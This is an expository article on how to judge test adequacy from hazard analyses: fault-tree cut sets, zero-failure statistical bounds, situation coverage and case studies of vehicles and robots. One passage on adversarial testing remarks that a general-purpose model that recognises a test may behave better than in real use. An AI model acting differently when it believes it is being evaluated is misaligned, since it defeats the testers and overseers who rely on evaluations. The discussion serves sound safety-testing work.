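The breadth-first search covered every requirement with 24 tests but left almost half the transitions untried. Hazard-driven testing is meant to do without covering everything, so this could be a good result, depending on what "covered" means. One of the tests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner print gives reason for doubt. The robot is in its "resume" state at 44 cm per second, with a desired speed of 45, and it accelerates to 45. The tool links this test to three requirements. One forbids acceleration in standby mode, and another forbids it at or above the desired speed. The robot is not in standby and is below the desired speed, so the result for at least these two requirements is "not exercised".

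The method makes this kind of mismatch likely. Most of the requirements the paper prints are prohibitions, and the engineers build the model to obey them. The robot never accelerates in such a model when it shouldn't, so a transition that shares the word "accelerate" with a prohibition will tend to be one where accelerating is allowed. To exercise the prohibition, a tester would have to bring the robot to 45 cm per second and check that it doesn't speed up further.

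Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also don't report running the tests on the robots. Their 100% means that every requirement has a linked test, and the number that the tests exercised and showed to be mitigated could be anywhere from 0 to 32. The links still help to find gaps, because a requirement with no linked test probably hasn't been tested. An earlier version of the method by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues has similar limits. It generated 487 tests for a cruise controller, or 197 without duplicates, which covered all the STPA requirements and 15 of the 18 actions in the model. The last step of the procedure is to run the tests on the software, but the example reports no results from that step.

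### Cut sets

A minimal cut set needs different treatment because its events together cause the accident. In *The software test case design Based on the SFTA and equivalence class*, Liu and Wu (2013) state that when a minimal cut set occurs, the top event must occur. If testers cause every event in the set, the result can only be "failed", however good the design is.

To test the mitigation, the engineers leave out one event at a time and check the barrier that remains, so a set K with k events takes k tests. Because K is minimal, no smaller part of it is a cut set, and the fault tree predicts that the system will survive each test. If the system fails a test, either the barrier is weaker than the engineers thought or the tree is wrong. The cut set counts as covered when all k tests end in "mitigated".

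For the train doors, k is 2, with one test for the edge sensor and one for the camera. The hot-water tank has three minimal cut sets, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, where A is the failure of the relief valve. These give six tests, but the three that leave out B, C or D are the same test, which causes A alone, so four tests are enough. In the test with the relief valve stuck, the temperature device, the controller and the gas valve must all work, and the tester should check that each did.

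A cut set can contain a single event. The example tree in Liu and Wu's paper has one such set, {x1}, and two sets of three events. If x1 happens, the top event follows, and there is no barrier left to test. Coverage will stay below 100% until the engineers add a barrier or find a way to prevent x1, which seems right for a safety criterion.

Causing every event in the set is still worth doing once, because it repeats the test with the safeguard switched off and so rules out the possibility that the system avoided the harm by luck. It also checks whether the tree describes the system correctly. Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, do this by generating tests from minimal cut sets and running them in a simulator. Any one fault under an OR gate should produce the effect, while faults under an AND gate should produce it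 only when all of them are present.

*Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) defines a cut set differently, as a condition that may cause the top event but isn't sufficient for it. This fits cases where timing matters, such as when the camera misses a passenger while the edge sensor is broken, but the passenger steps back in time. Under this definition too, if testers cause every event in a cut set and nothing bad happens, they gain no evidence of mitigation, because they have disabled all the barriers in the set and the good outcome was luck.

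### Published criteria based on fault trees

Liu and Wu come close to a coverage criterion for cut sets. They write one group of tests for each minimal cut set and treat each event in it as an input with a few typical values. A set whose three events have three, three and two typical values gets 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 tests. In an example with three minimal cut sets, they need 28 tests, compared with 78 if they use all the cut sets they found, including those that aren't minimal. (Their typical values actually multiply out to 76.)

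Their groups don't separate tests of mitigation from the rest. Two of the three minimal cut sets have three events, each with one valid and one invalid value, which makes eight combinations per set. If an invalid value means the fault is present, one combination has all three faults and should end in the accident. Three have two faults and test the remaining barrier. The other four have one fault or none. A tester who reports only that all eight ran hasn't shown whether the system avoided the accident in the three that test mitigation.

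Other researchers combine a model of how a system fails with a model of how it normally behaves. Gario and Andrews, in *Fail-safe Testing of Safety-critical Systems*, convert the fault model into the same type as the behavioural model so that they can merge the two. Elakeili (2015), in *Fail-Safe Test Generation*, starts instead from existing tests of normal behaviour. She models the mitigation separately, generates the steps it should go through, and inserts them into those tests at selected points of failure. Testers can then vary when a failure happens. For example, a self-check may have time to catch an edge sensor that breaks before the doors start to close, but may not have time to catch one that breaks halfway through.

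Testers also have to decide how many of these combinations to require. *Testing Mitigation in Safety Critical Systems* (Elakeili, Yoon and Andrews, 2020) compares several criteria and notes the usual trade-off that stronger criteria are better at finding defects but take more work to satisfy. None of this work seems to have produced a standard measure. *Bridging the Gap between Testing and Safety Certification* (Gannous, Andrews and Gallina) describes one of the methods, fail-safe model-based testing, as a recent academic proposal that still needs compelling arguments before developers of aircraft software will adopt it.

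### Making a camera miss somebody

"Camera misses the person" is harder to trigger than a disconnected edge sensor because the miss happens inside a learned component, and testers can't directly switch off the network's ability to see people. They can cause a miss in at least three ways.

The simplest way to cause a miss is to override the network's output so that the controller receives "clear" whatever is in front of the camera. This works every time. It is a good way to test the edge sensor, which has the same job regardless of what caused the miss, but it provides no information about the network.

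Testers can also tamper with the picture before it reaches the network. Reiter and colleagues did this in a simulation of a driving assistant for electric cars. A camera films the road, one program looks for circles in the picture, another classifies the circles as speed signs, and the assistant tells the driver when to coast or brake. The researchers could make the camera stop sending pictures, freeze it on one picture, or corrupt some pixels in a horizontal line, in a vertical line or at random. Before each run with a fault, they recorded a run without one, and monitors compared the two. The monitors can detect values that are wrong, early, late, erratic or no longer changing.

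According to the fault tree, corrupted pixels would lead the assistant to give a wrong hint, but in the simulation the hint was late. The fault-free run reported the speed limit after 28.8 seconds, and the run with a corrupted horizontal line reported it after 29.1 seconds. The line hid the sign while the car was far away, but the car kept filming as it approached, and the classifier read the sign correctly in a later picture. The researchers concluded that a wrong reading was very unlikely, since a corrupted picture mostly led to no reading, and they added the late reading to the tree.

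This suggests two precautions for the train doors. First, testers have to check the network's output before they count a test, because corrupting the picture may not cause the intended failure. If the network responds to a damaged picture by reporting a person, the controller keeps the doors open and the edge sensor goes untested. Second, testers have to decide how long the fault lasts. If the system misses someone in a single picture, it may detect them in the next one, before the door has moved far. But if the camera freezes on an empty doorway, the network will keep reporting "clear" while passengers walk through, even if it interprets every picture correctly.

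The third way is to use a real picture that the network gets wrong, such as one of a passenger in a heavy winter coat. This is the most realistic way because nobody has tampered with anything. But testers have to find such pictures first, and a retrained network may recognise those passengers and miss others.

None of these methods helps with the other test of the same cut set, in which the edge sensor is disconnected and the camera is the only barrier left. Testers want the camera to succeed in this test, and they have to choose whom to put in front of it. Under the formula, one dummy in good light is enough for the item to count as exercised and mitigated, because the test exercises the item, the camera keeps the doors open, and no test has ended in a loss.

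## How much testing does each hazard need?

If a simple device such as the edge sensor passes one test, that is fairly good evidence that it will pass the next, because the strip reacts to pressure in much the same way whoever leans on it. But a neural network that detects a dummy in good light may still miss a child at dusk.

Some learned systems also respond differently to identical inputs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, choose one word after another, usually with some randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each under varying settings. Depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) varied for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even with the randomness turned off, it varied for 5% to 12%, probably because of rounding in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

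Such variation can reverse a comparison. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same 200 prompts twice on the same saved models. One retrained model gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the original in the first run, and 5.5 points less often in the second. More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks that involve taking actions and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

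### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate of a mitigation, meaning the share of cases in which it fails when the hazard threatens in real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a failure rate they want to rule out, and run enough tests that a system that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

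(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single pass therefore rules out only failure rates of 95% or more. Ruling out a small failure rate p takes roughly 3/p tests, so a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the input space, just as a pollster needs about as many voters in a large country as in a small one.

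Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is different from a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound, which testers could calculate only by also stating what they believed before the tests. They cite a target from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where a safety system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The formula gives 46,050 tests for 99% confidence in that target.

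Hazard-driven adequacy requires that no test end in the loss, so after a failure the engineers return to the design and restart the count with fresh tests. They can't keep drawing new sets of 299 tests until one has no failures, because a system that fails 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of producing such a set within ten attempts. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises a related concern, that developers may already have tuned the system to pass.

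### Twenty hazards at once

Ruling out a 1% failure rate separately for each of 20 hazards takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 tests. But each of the 20 results has its own chance of being wrong. If all 20 mitigations failed 1% of the time, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one passed all 299 of its tests.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% among the hazards, which leaves 0.25% for each. Solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025 gives 597 tests per hazard, or 11,940 in total. The correction works even if the results for different hazards are related. It only doubles the number of tests, because raising confidence takes far fewer extra tests than showing a lower failure rate.

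A team may not need the correction if it tests one finished version and accepts it only if all 5,980 tests pass. If even one mitigation had a failure rate of 1% or more, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing its tests. The correction matters when a team tests mitigations one at a time, keeping those that pass and reworking the rest, because weak mitigations that passed by luck then stay in.

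A system must also be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing every test. If every mitigation failed once in 1,000 cases, the system would have about a 0.25% chance of passing all 5,980 tests. For a 90% chance, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 57,000.

### Easy tests, repeated tests and poor judges

These numbers hold only if the tests are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in use, and if the testers recognise every failure.

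The first requirement, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), is that a test case should come up in testing as often as it does in operation. Suppose 5% of the people in train doorways wear heavy winter coats, and the network misses a fifth of them but nobody else. Its failure rate is then 1%. A team that films only in summer could run a million tests without a failure, while a team that films only people in heavy coats would measure a failure rate of 20%.

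Adversarial tests, in which someone searches for inputs that make the system fail, have the same problem as the winter-only tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes them as good for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often failures occur, because the testers adapt to what they find. A determined search that finds nothing is reassuring, but testers can't enter it in the formula as n clean tests. A general-purpose model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use.

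Independence fails when testers count 299 frames from one video as 299 tests. Salako and Zhao use a model in which λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is then

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent, λ equals p and the expression reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and λ is 90%, the system has a 73% chance of passing 299 tests, compared with 5% if the tests are independent. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 2,956 tests. If λ is 100%, the system has a 99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

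Even a little doubt that test results are independent can matter. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence that could be justified after a run of clean tests by an assessor who began with a 5% suspicion that successive results were positively correlated. As the run gets longer, this confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

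The simplest remedy is to use a new passenger, or a new prompt, for every test. Running each new input once also accounts for the system's own randomness, because the results then vary both with the input and with the run. Repeated runs on one input show how reliably the system handles that input. When testers do repeat runs, they should treat the input as the unit of analysis. *AgentS4D* (2026), which covers 6,560 runs, calculates its margins of error by resampling the 76 underlying tasks instead of the individual runs.

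An unreliable judge also weakens the bound. If the judge misses half the failures, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and ruling it out takes 598 tests instead of 299. Larsen had two language models judge the answers of two of the tested models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* recorded an answer as safe whenever the call to the judge failed, which could make a model look safer than it was. Testers of the train doors at least have a log of each test.

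### Input coverage within a hazard

Testers who work from a hazard list therefore still have to cover part of the input space, so a sceptic might ask what they gain from the list.

A hazard list makes the testing problem smaller because it identifies dangerous conditions that testers can create on purpose. If somebody is in the doorway at one train-door closing in 1,000, testers who only watched trains would need about 299,000 closings to see 299 relevant ones. Testers with a hazard list also know what counts as a failure and which failure rate they want to rule out, so they can tell when to stop. Neuron coverage doesn't identify a dangerous condition or give testers a stopping point.

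Nuclear engineers have sampled within hazards in a similar way. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) worked on such a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*. According to the NRC, they took scenarios from a test reactor's existing risk assessment, simulated realistic inputs for each, and fed those inputs to the digital system. The NRC says they treated accidents separately because temperatures and pressures follow different patterns in different accidents, so the same software may be more likely to fail in one than in another.

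But a network with a low average failure rate can still fail often for one group of people. Suppose one in 100 people in the doorway uses a wheelchair, and the network misses half of them but nobody else. Its failure rate is 0.5%, so the claim that the rate is below 1% would be true. A random set of 299 people would include about three wheelchair users, and the network would have a 22% chance of passing. Few railways would accept such a door, so testers also need to divide the people and conditions within a hazard into groups.

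### Situation coverage

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, propose a way to do this for robots, partly in response to testing with small sets of scripted scenarios. They imagine a delivery robot that swerves off the road to avoid a crash and skids towards a group of children because its software doesn't account for how snow behaves. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, testers could try all three without noticing that it can't handle snow.

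Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the system has faced in testing. In one example, roads can meet from four compass directions, which gives 15 possible junction shapes. At each one, a self-driving car may meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 situations to cover. In a stricter version, a situation counts as covered only if the car had to react to the other road user at that junction. This resembles the requirement that a test must exercise a hazard.

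For the doors, five kinds of passenger, four kinds of light and three kinds of clothing would also make 60 boxes. Alexander and colleagues suggest running perhaps ten varied tests in each box, or 600 in total, but ten passes in a box rule out only failure rates above 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% in every box would take 60 × 299 = 17,940 tests for a single hazard, so testers may have to apply this stricter standard only to the groups they worry about most.

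Test generators for situation coverage may also spread their tests evenly. The one in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) aims for a nearly uniform distribution, whereas real passengers and lighting are not uniform. To estimate the overall failure rate, testers have to weight each box by how often it occurs:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₀p₆₀

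Here wⱼ is the share of real cases that fall in box j, and pⱼ is the failure rate there.

Alexander and colleagues call tests taken from safety analysis a strong alternative to their own method. But such analysis is mostly done by hand on paper and is poorly suited to complex combinations, while a computer can generate thousands of them. Testers who describe the surroundings instead of the robot's requirements are also less likely to repeat the programmers' mistaken assumptions. A situation grid can therefore add conditions that nobody wrote down as a loss scenario, and testers can use the hazard list to decide whether the system passed.

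The grid has gaps too. If nobody includes snow, filling every box won't test for it, and testers can fill all 60 boxes without trying the speeds and timings that reveal a fault. Alexander and colleagues advise against relying on situation coverage alone. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) apply situation coverage to a drone in a mine and acknowledge that choosing which features to combine doesn't determine how much testing is enough.

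Testers also have to keep track of the situations that never occurred in their tests. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, combine a grid of 16 situations with safety requirements from a hazard analysis, but they drop any situation that didn't occur during testing. In their example this removes four of the 16, and they acknowledge that it can exclude rare but dangerous situations.

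### Dividing the budget

Giving every hazard 299 tests would be simple, but it makes little sense if one hazard threatens every hour and another once a year. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, derive the tolerable failure rate from severity and exposure. Their unit is a type of traffic scenario, which they compare to a hazard in traditional risk assessment. If λᵢ is the highest tolerable rate of outcomes of severity i or worse (unrelated to the λ above), and eₙ is how often scenario n occurs, the tolerable share of failures is

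l = λᵢ / eₙ

Here is how this might work for the doors, with invented numbers:

| Condition | How often it occurs | Outcome | Tolerable rate | Tolerable share | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the doorway as the doors close | Once an hour | Serious injury | Once in 100,000 hours | 0.001% | 299,572 |
| Person in the doorway as the doors close | Once an hour | Bruise | Once in 100 hours | 1% | 299 |
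| Open request away from a platform | Once in 1,000 hours | Serious injury | Once in 100,000 hours | 1% | 299 |

Myers and Saigol let testers choose how many tests each scenario gets, so testers can run more on the demanding ones. Within a scenario, the cases must still occur in realistic proportions. Testers also shouldn't let good results on one hazard make up for bad results on another. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since averaging could hide the failures of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

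For severe and common hazards, the number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical. Myers and Saigol consider a tolerable failure rate of one in 10 million, which they base on fatal crashes in the UK. Even 10 million simulations without a failure wouldn't show that a vehicle meets this limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of passing them all. The formula requires about 30 million. A regulator could instead presume the vehicle safe until the tests prove otherwise, but then a lack of evidence would count in the manufacturer's favour.

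Testers can learn more from each run if they record how close it came to failure. When serious crashes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting lesser events, such as the times a vehicle cuts into its safety margin. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly estimate each prompt's probability q of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refused when they tried it. They convert q to a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method depends heavily on those ten prompts and assumes that the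 larger set comes from the same source.

Another way to save tests is to rely partly on a simpler safeguard. For the serious injury in the first row, the camera and the edge sensor are allowed to both fail in at most one case in 100,000. If 29,956 clean tests on a mechanical rig show that the edge sensor fails less than once in 10,000 closings, the camera only has to miss fewer than one person in ten, which takes 29 clean tests to show. The railway would probably still want a better camera, because the door would bump into a lot of passengers. This calculation gives 95% confidence in each safeguard separately and assumes that they fail independently, so testers would still have to try the two together on a frosty morning.

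## What happened when engineers derived tests from hazards?

Engineers have derived tests from hazard analyses for a driverless pod, a campus shuttle, an emergency steering system and a robot arm. Their studies provide good evidence that engineers can turn a hazard analysis into tests, but very little evidence that these tests find more dangerous faults than the same number of tests chosen in some other way.

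### Testing how a system fails

Much of this work comes from the University of Warwick. In *The Science of Testing*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) drew on interviews with eighteen experts on driver assistance and automated driving. The industry traditionally tests whether a system meets its requirements, which shows how it works. Khastgir and colleagues proposed also testing how it may fail. In these hazard-based tests, testers identify the hazards, create scenarios for them, and decide what counts as a pass in each scenario.

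*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) describes how analysts used STPA to derive tests for a pod, a slow electric shuttle without a driver. They named four losses, from a death to a journey that takes too long, and five hazards. They then derived 70 unsafe control actions from the 12 control actions in the pod's control structure. The unsafe control actions gave testers 250 parameters to vary and more than 3,000 test scenarios.

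In one of the unsafe control actions, the pod is moving towards an obstacle and its path planner doesn't brake. The planner might have wrongly recorded the path as clear. One possible cause is that the data from all the sensors arrive late. The readings are then out of date but still consistent with each other, so a check for inconsistent readings misses the problem. To test this, engineers vary the pod's speed, the obstacle's position, the length of the delay and the type of sensor data. They invert the planner's mistake to get the pass criterion, which is that the planner must not treat the path as clear.

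This danger is specific and plausible, and testers could easily miss it if they just drove the pod around. Khastgir's presentation gives the number of scenarios, but not how many the pod failed.

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* extends the method to the safety driver in a prototype automated vehicle. In one scenario, the vehicle is travelling at 50 mph, 50 metres from a sign that lowers the speed limit to 30 mph. The automation is off, but the testers have made the dashboard show that it is on to see whether the driver will wait for the vehicle to slow down by itself instead of braking.

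The method produced 635 scenarios:

| What the driver interacts with | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 276 |
| Steering wheel | 124 |
| Accelerator | 85 |
| Electric parking brake | 77 |
| Switching the automation on or off | 73 |

The pass criteria are a little odd because they concern the driver's beliefs. In the dashboard example, the driver passes if they don't believe the automation is on. Testers can't observe a belief directly, but they can see whether the driver brakes. A driver who trusts a false indicator is behaving reasonably, so a failed test would be a reason to improve the indicator or add a second warning.

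The researchers used the scenarios in simulation and on real vehicles but don't report how many tests failed. They describe the 635 scenarios as a massive reduction from the 11 billion miles of driving that earlier research had called for, but the comparison is misleading because passing the scenarios wouldn't show what the miles were meant to show. According to Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues, in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, it would take 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers.

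### Finding the values that cause a failure

Testers can learn from a hazard analysis that they should vary a pedestrian's speed, but not which speeds are dangerous. Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this limit of tests based on STPA and use a search to find the dangerous values. In their example, a pedestrian steps out from behind other cars into the path of a slow automated vehicle, and the unsafe control action is braking too gently. The search varies the speeds of the pedestrian and the vehicle, the pedestrian's angle and the braking rate.

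The researchers first turn the pass criterion into a function ρ that is negative when the system fails. To show how, they use the rule that a vehicle must stay below 10 km/h when it has less than 20% of its fuel left:

ρ = max(fuel − 0.2, 10 − speed)

At 30 km/h with 10% of its fuel left, the vehicle's score ρ is max(−0.1, −20) = −0.1, so it fails. With half a tank, ρ is at least 0.3, so the vehicle passes at any speed.

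The value of ρ also shows how close a test came to failure, which helps the search move towards dangerous values. The search method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. This saves time when simulations are slow. Once the search finds a failure, it excludes the surrounding region and continues elsewhere, because the same scenario may fail in several ways. The hazard analysis provides the scenario and the definition of failure, and the search looks for values that cause that failure.

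If simulations take little computing time, testers can try a dense grid of values. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) did this in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* for a system that steers or skids a car around an obstacle in an emergency. In their main example, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction. They combined STPA with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard method in the car industry. They also used a state machine, a diagram of the system's states and the events that move it from one to another.

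The analysis identified four unsafe control actions. The system could fail to make an evasive manoeuvre, make one when there is no hazard, make one at the wrong time, or end one too soon or too late. The researchers then ran 1,880 simulations that varied speed, road friction and time to collision (how soon the car would hit the truck if nothing changed).

Basic physics gives a useful check on the results. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking alone is therefore enough only if the time to collision is at least

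v / (2μg)

At 50 km/h, this is about 0.7 seconds on a dry road and 2 seconds on snow with a friction of 0.35.

In the main set of 1,165 simulations, all on a dry road, steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases, compared with 45% for braking alone. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. The car could reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid in only 22 cases. A coarser grid of 25 simulations had misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes by up to half a second, so testers who ran too few simulations could easily have been wrong about when the manoeuvre works.

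Arab and colleagues claim 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions "by construction", because they generate the scenarios from the list. That is a much weaker claim than showing that every item was tested and mitigated. The simulations vary the conditions under which a truck blocks the road, so it's hard to see how they could test whether the system swerves when there is no hazard, which is one of the unsafe control actions. About 18% of the main simulations ended in a crash that the system could neither avoid nor soften. The simulations assume that the car has already detected the truck, so they don't test the part of the system most likely to rely on a neural network. The paper was still under review at a journal.

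### Faults that the tests revealed

*Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports actual failures from a study of a shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo. Sun, Zhang and colleagues combined STPA with a hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply phrases such as "less than intended" or "intermittent" to each function and ask what could go wrong. They found 35 malfunctions in five parts of the system and five hazardous conditions for the vehicle as a whole.

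They then simulated the shuttle following a lane, crossing a junction and pulling in at a bus stop. At the junction, each of five positions could be empty or hold one of three types of vehicle, and there could be zero, one or two pedestrians. That makes 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 combinations, and they found errors in 1,130 of them, or 37%.

One error was a deadlock in which the shuttle got stuck in the middle of the junction when other vehicles started from two particular positions. This danger was not in the STPA analysis. The researchers found it because they tried all the combinations of vehicles and pedestrians, including those that didn't match any entry in the analysis.

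Many of the 1,130 combinations may have the same cause, so they shouldn't be counted as 1,130 separate faults. The researchers also count some errors that aren't dangerous in themselves. At the bus stop, for example, the shuttle can fail because another vehicle stays alongside and blocks the stopping area. The researchers ran 100 tests on each of the 512 combinations at the bus stop. Even if a combination passed all 100, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

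A study of a robot arm also revealed gaps in the hazard analysis. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) simulated a workplace where a person puts metal parts on a bench and an arm carries them to a welding machine. The real arm works inside a cage, which the simulation replaced with a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters its area.

The researchers used STPA and monitored the simulation for three hazards: the arm moving too fast for the area it was in, moving too fast near a person or object, or being in a collision. They also monitored two unsafe control actions, in which the arm moves while something is in its area or stops before reaching its target. They expected a hazard to occur only when an unsafe control action did too.

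Across 6,000 simulated setups, they found many cases where this was wrong. In some, the person collided with an arm that wasn't moving. The analysts hadn't listed the person's movements as control actions because nothing in their model controlled the person. In others, the arm moved too fast, but neither of the monitored unsafe control actions concerned speed. The full analysis included some about speed, but only for actions that weren't simulated, such as handing over a part, and even those didn't cover every case.

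Lesage and Alexander also found that the arm could reach outside its area and hit somebody. The testers would have missed these cases if they had watched only for the arm moving in an obstructed area, so monitoring the hazards directly is worthwhile even with a detailed list of unsafe control actions. Some of the collisions may have been harmless, because the simulation counted any contact, however gentle.

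### Tests for known weaknesses of neural networks

These studies mostly leave out the neural networks that recognise objects, or represent their mistakes as noise. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested two such networks directly, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks the railway track in pictures taken from a train.

They start from classes of defects, such as sensitivity to noise or a lack of data for certain weather, and collect or create images that might reveal each class. They call a test set adequate if it reveals defects from every class that engineers have identified as safety-critical. This resembles hazard-driven adequacy, but the classes in their experiments come from measures of data quality instead of an analysis of how a car or train could hurt someone.

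The researchers altered existing images instead of collecting new ones:

| Task | Measure | Before | Change to the images | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Share of signs missed | 3.33% | Snow | 32.6% |
| Stop signs | Share of signs missed | 3.33% | Changes that produce new patterns of neuron activity | 98.33% |
| Railway track | Overlap with the correct areas | 57.68% | Fog | 43.87% |
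| Railway track | Overlap with the correct areas | 57.89% | Random noise | Under 5% |

The result for fog shows how a coverage score can mislead. Before the researchers added fog, the railway images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the score did not measure whether the images included fog.

Sahu and Carlan treat a fall in performance as a sign that the new images are good tests, but a completely black image would also lower performance. A fall matters for safety only if the system could encounter similar images and the mistakes could lead to a hazard. The researchers recognise the first condition and say that engineers should check whether images altered to fool the network could occur in real use. The second condition is harder to judge from the overlap score, because the score is an average over the different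 kinds of area in the picture and doesn't show whether the network misplaced the edge of a bush or failed to see a person on the track.

The experiments do show how testers could check a mitigation. Sahu and Carlan added a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. Among the snowy images it let through, the network missed 7.9% of the stop signs, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. A car would still need a safe way to respond when the monitor rejects an image, and testers would have to check that response too.

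### Comparisons with other tests

To show that hazard-derived tests are better at finding dangerous faults, researchers would have to compare them with random, combinatorial or coverage-guided tests, using the same budget for each. Such experiments seem to be rare. Here is what the studies compared:

| Study | Starting point | Tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khastgir | 70 unsafe control actions | Over 3,000 scenarios | None |
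| *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* | Unsafe control actions involving the driver | 635 scenarios | None |
| Arab and colleagues | 4 unsafe control actions | 1,880 simulations | Steering and braking |
| Sun and colleagues | 35 malfunctions, 5 hazardous conditions | 3,072 combinations at the junction | Estimated saving over coverage-driven tests |
| Lesage and Alexander | 3 hazards, 2 unsafe control actions | 6,000 simulations | Guided and random search |
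| Sahu and Carlan | Classes of defects | Altered images | Performance before and after |

The improvement from 45% to 81% at the T-junction shows that steering avoids more crashes than braking, but it doesn't show whether one set of tests finds more faults than another.

Sun and colleagues say they avoided at least 53% of the tests for errors in perception that coverage-driven testing would have required. They gradually increased the error in the positions of surrounding objects. At about 0.47 metres the shuttle failed too often, so they stopped and assumed that it would also fail with larger errors. This is a sensible way to save time, but testers could do it without a hazard analysis. The 53% also doesn't show how many faults the tests found.

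Lesage and Alexander gave each of six search methods the same budget of 1,000 simulations. One method chose setups at random, while the other five used earlier results to choose the next setup. They scored each setup by giving 10 points for each hazard and one for each unsafe control action. With three hazards and two unsafe control actions, the maximum score was 32.

Guided search had almost no advantage over random search, which also reached 32 points. All six methods triggered every hazard and unsafe control action. Random search tried 54.8% of the combinations of two conditions, such as a fast arm and a nearby person, and the other methods tried between 54.1% and 55.0%.

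This is weak evidence against guided search because the hazards were so easy to trigger. With five of the six methods, every setup tested led to a hazard or an unsafe control action. Guidance might help more with a well-protected robot that is rarely in danger. The experiment also doesn't compare testing with and without a hazard list, because all six methods used the same list to recognise hazards.

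Another experiment, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car (2019)*, planted seven faults in the software of a simulated car. It compared random road maps with maps chosen to cover more traffic situations. On average, a random map revealed 4.50 faults and a map chosen for coverage revealed 5.05. About 20% of the random maps and 27% of the maps chosen for coverage revealed all seven. The researchers didn't consider the difference significant. But random testing was particularly poor at revealing two of the faults, probably because they appeared only when the car was overtaking.

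The experiment measured coverage of situations, not hazards, but researchers could adapt its design. They could ask people who hadn't seen the hazard list to plant dangerous faults in a system, then give each testing method the same number of runs and count the faults it finds.

A simple calculation shows when hazard-derived tests are likely to do better. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing (2025)* compares sampling tests at random from ordinary driving with dividing the test budget equally among kinds of scenario. If only one kind is prone to failure, dividing the budget works better when that kind is rare in ordinary driving, because it then gets more tests than random sampling would give it.

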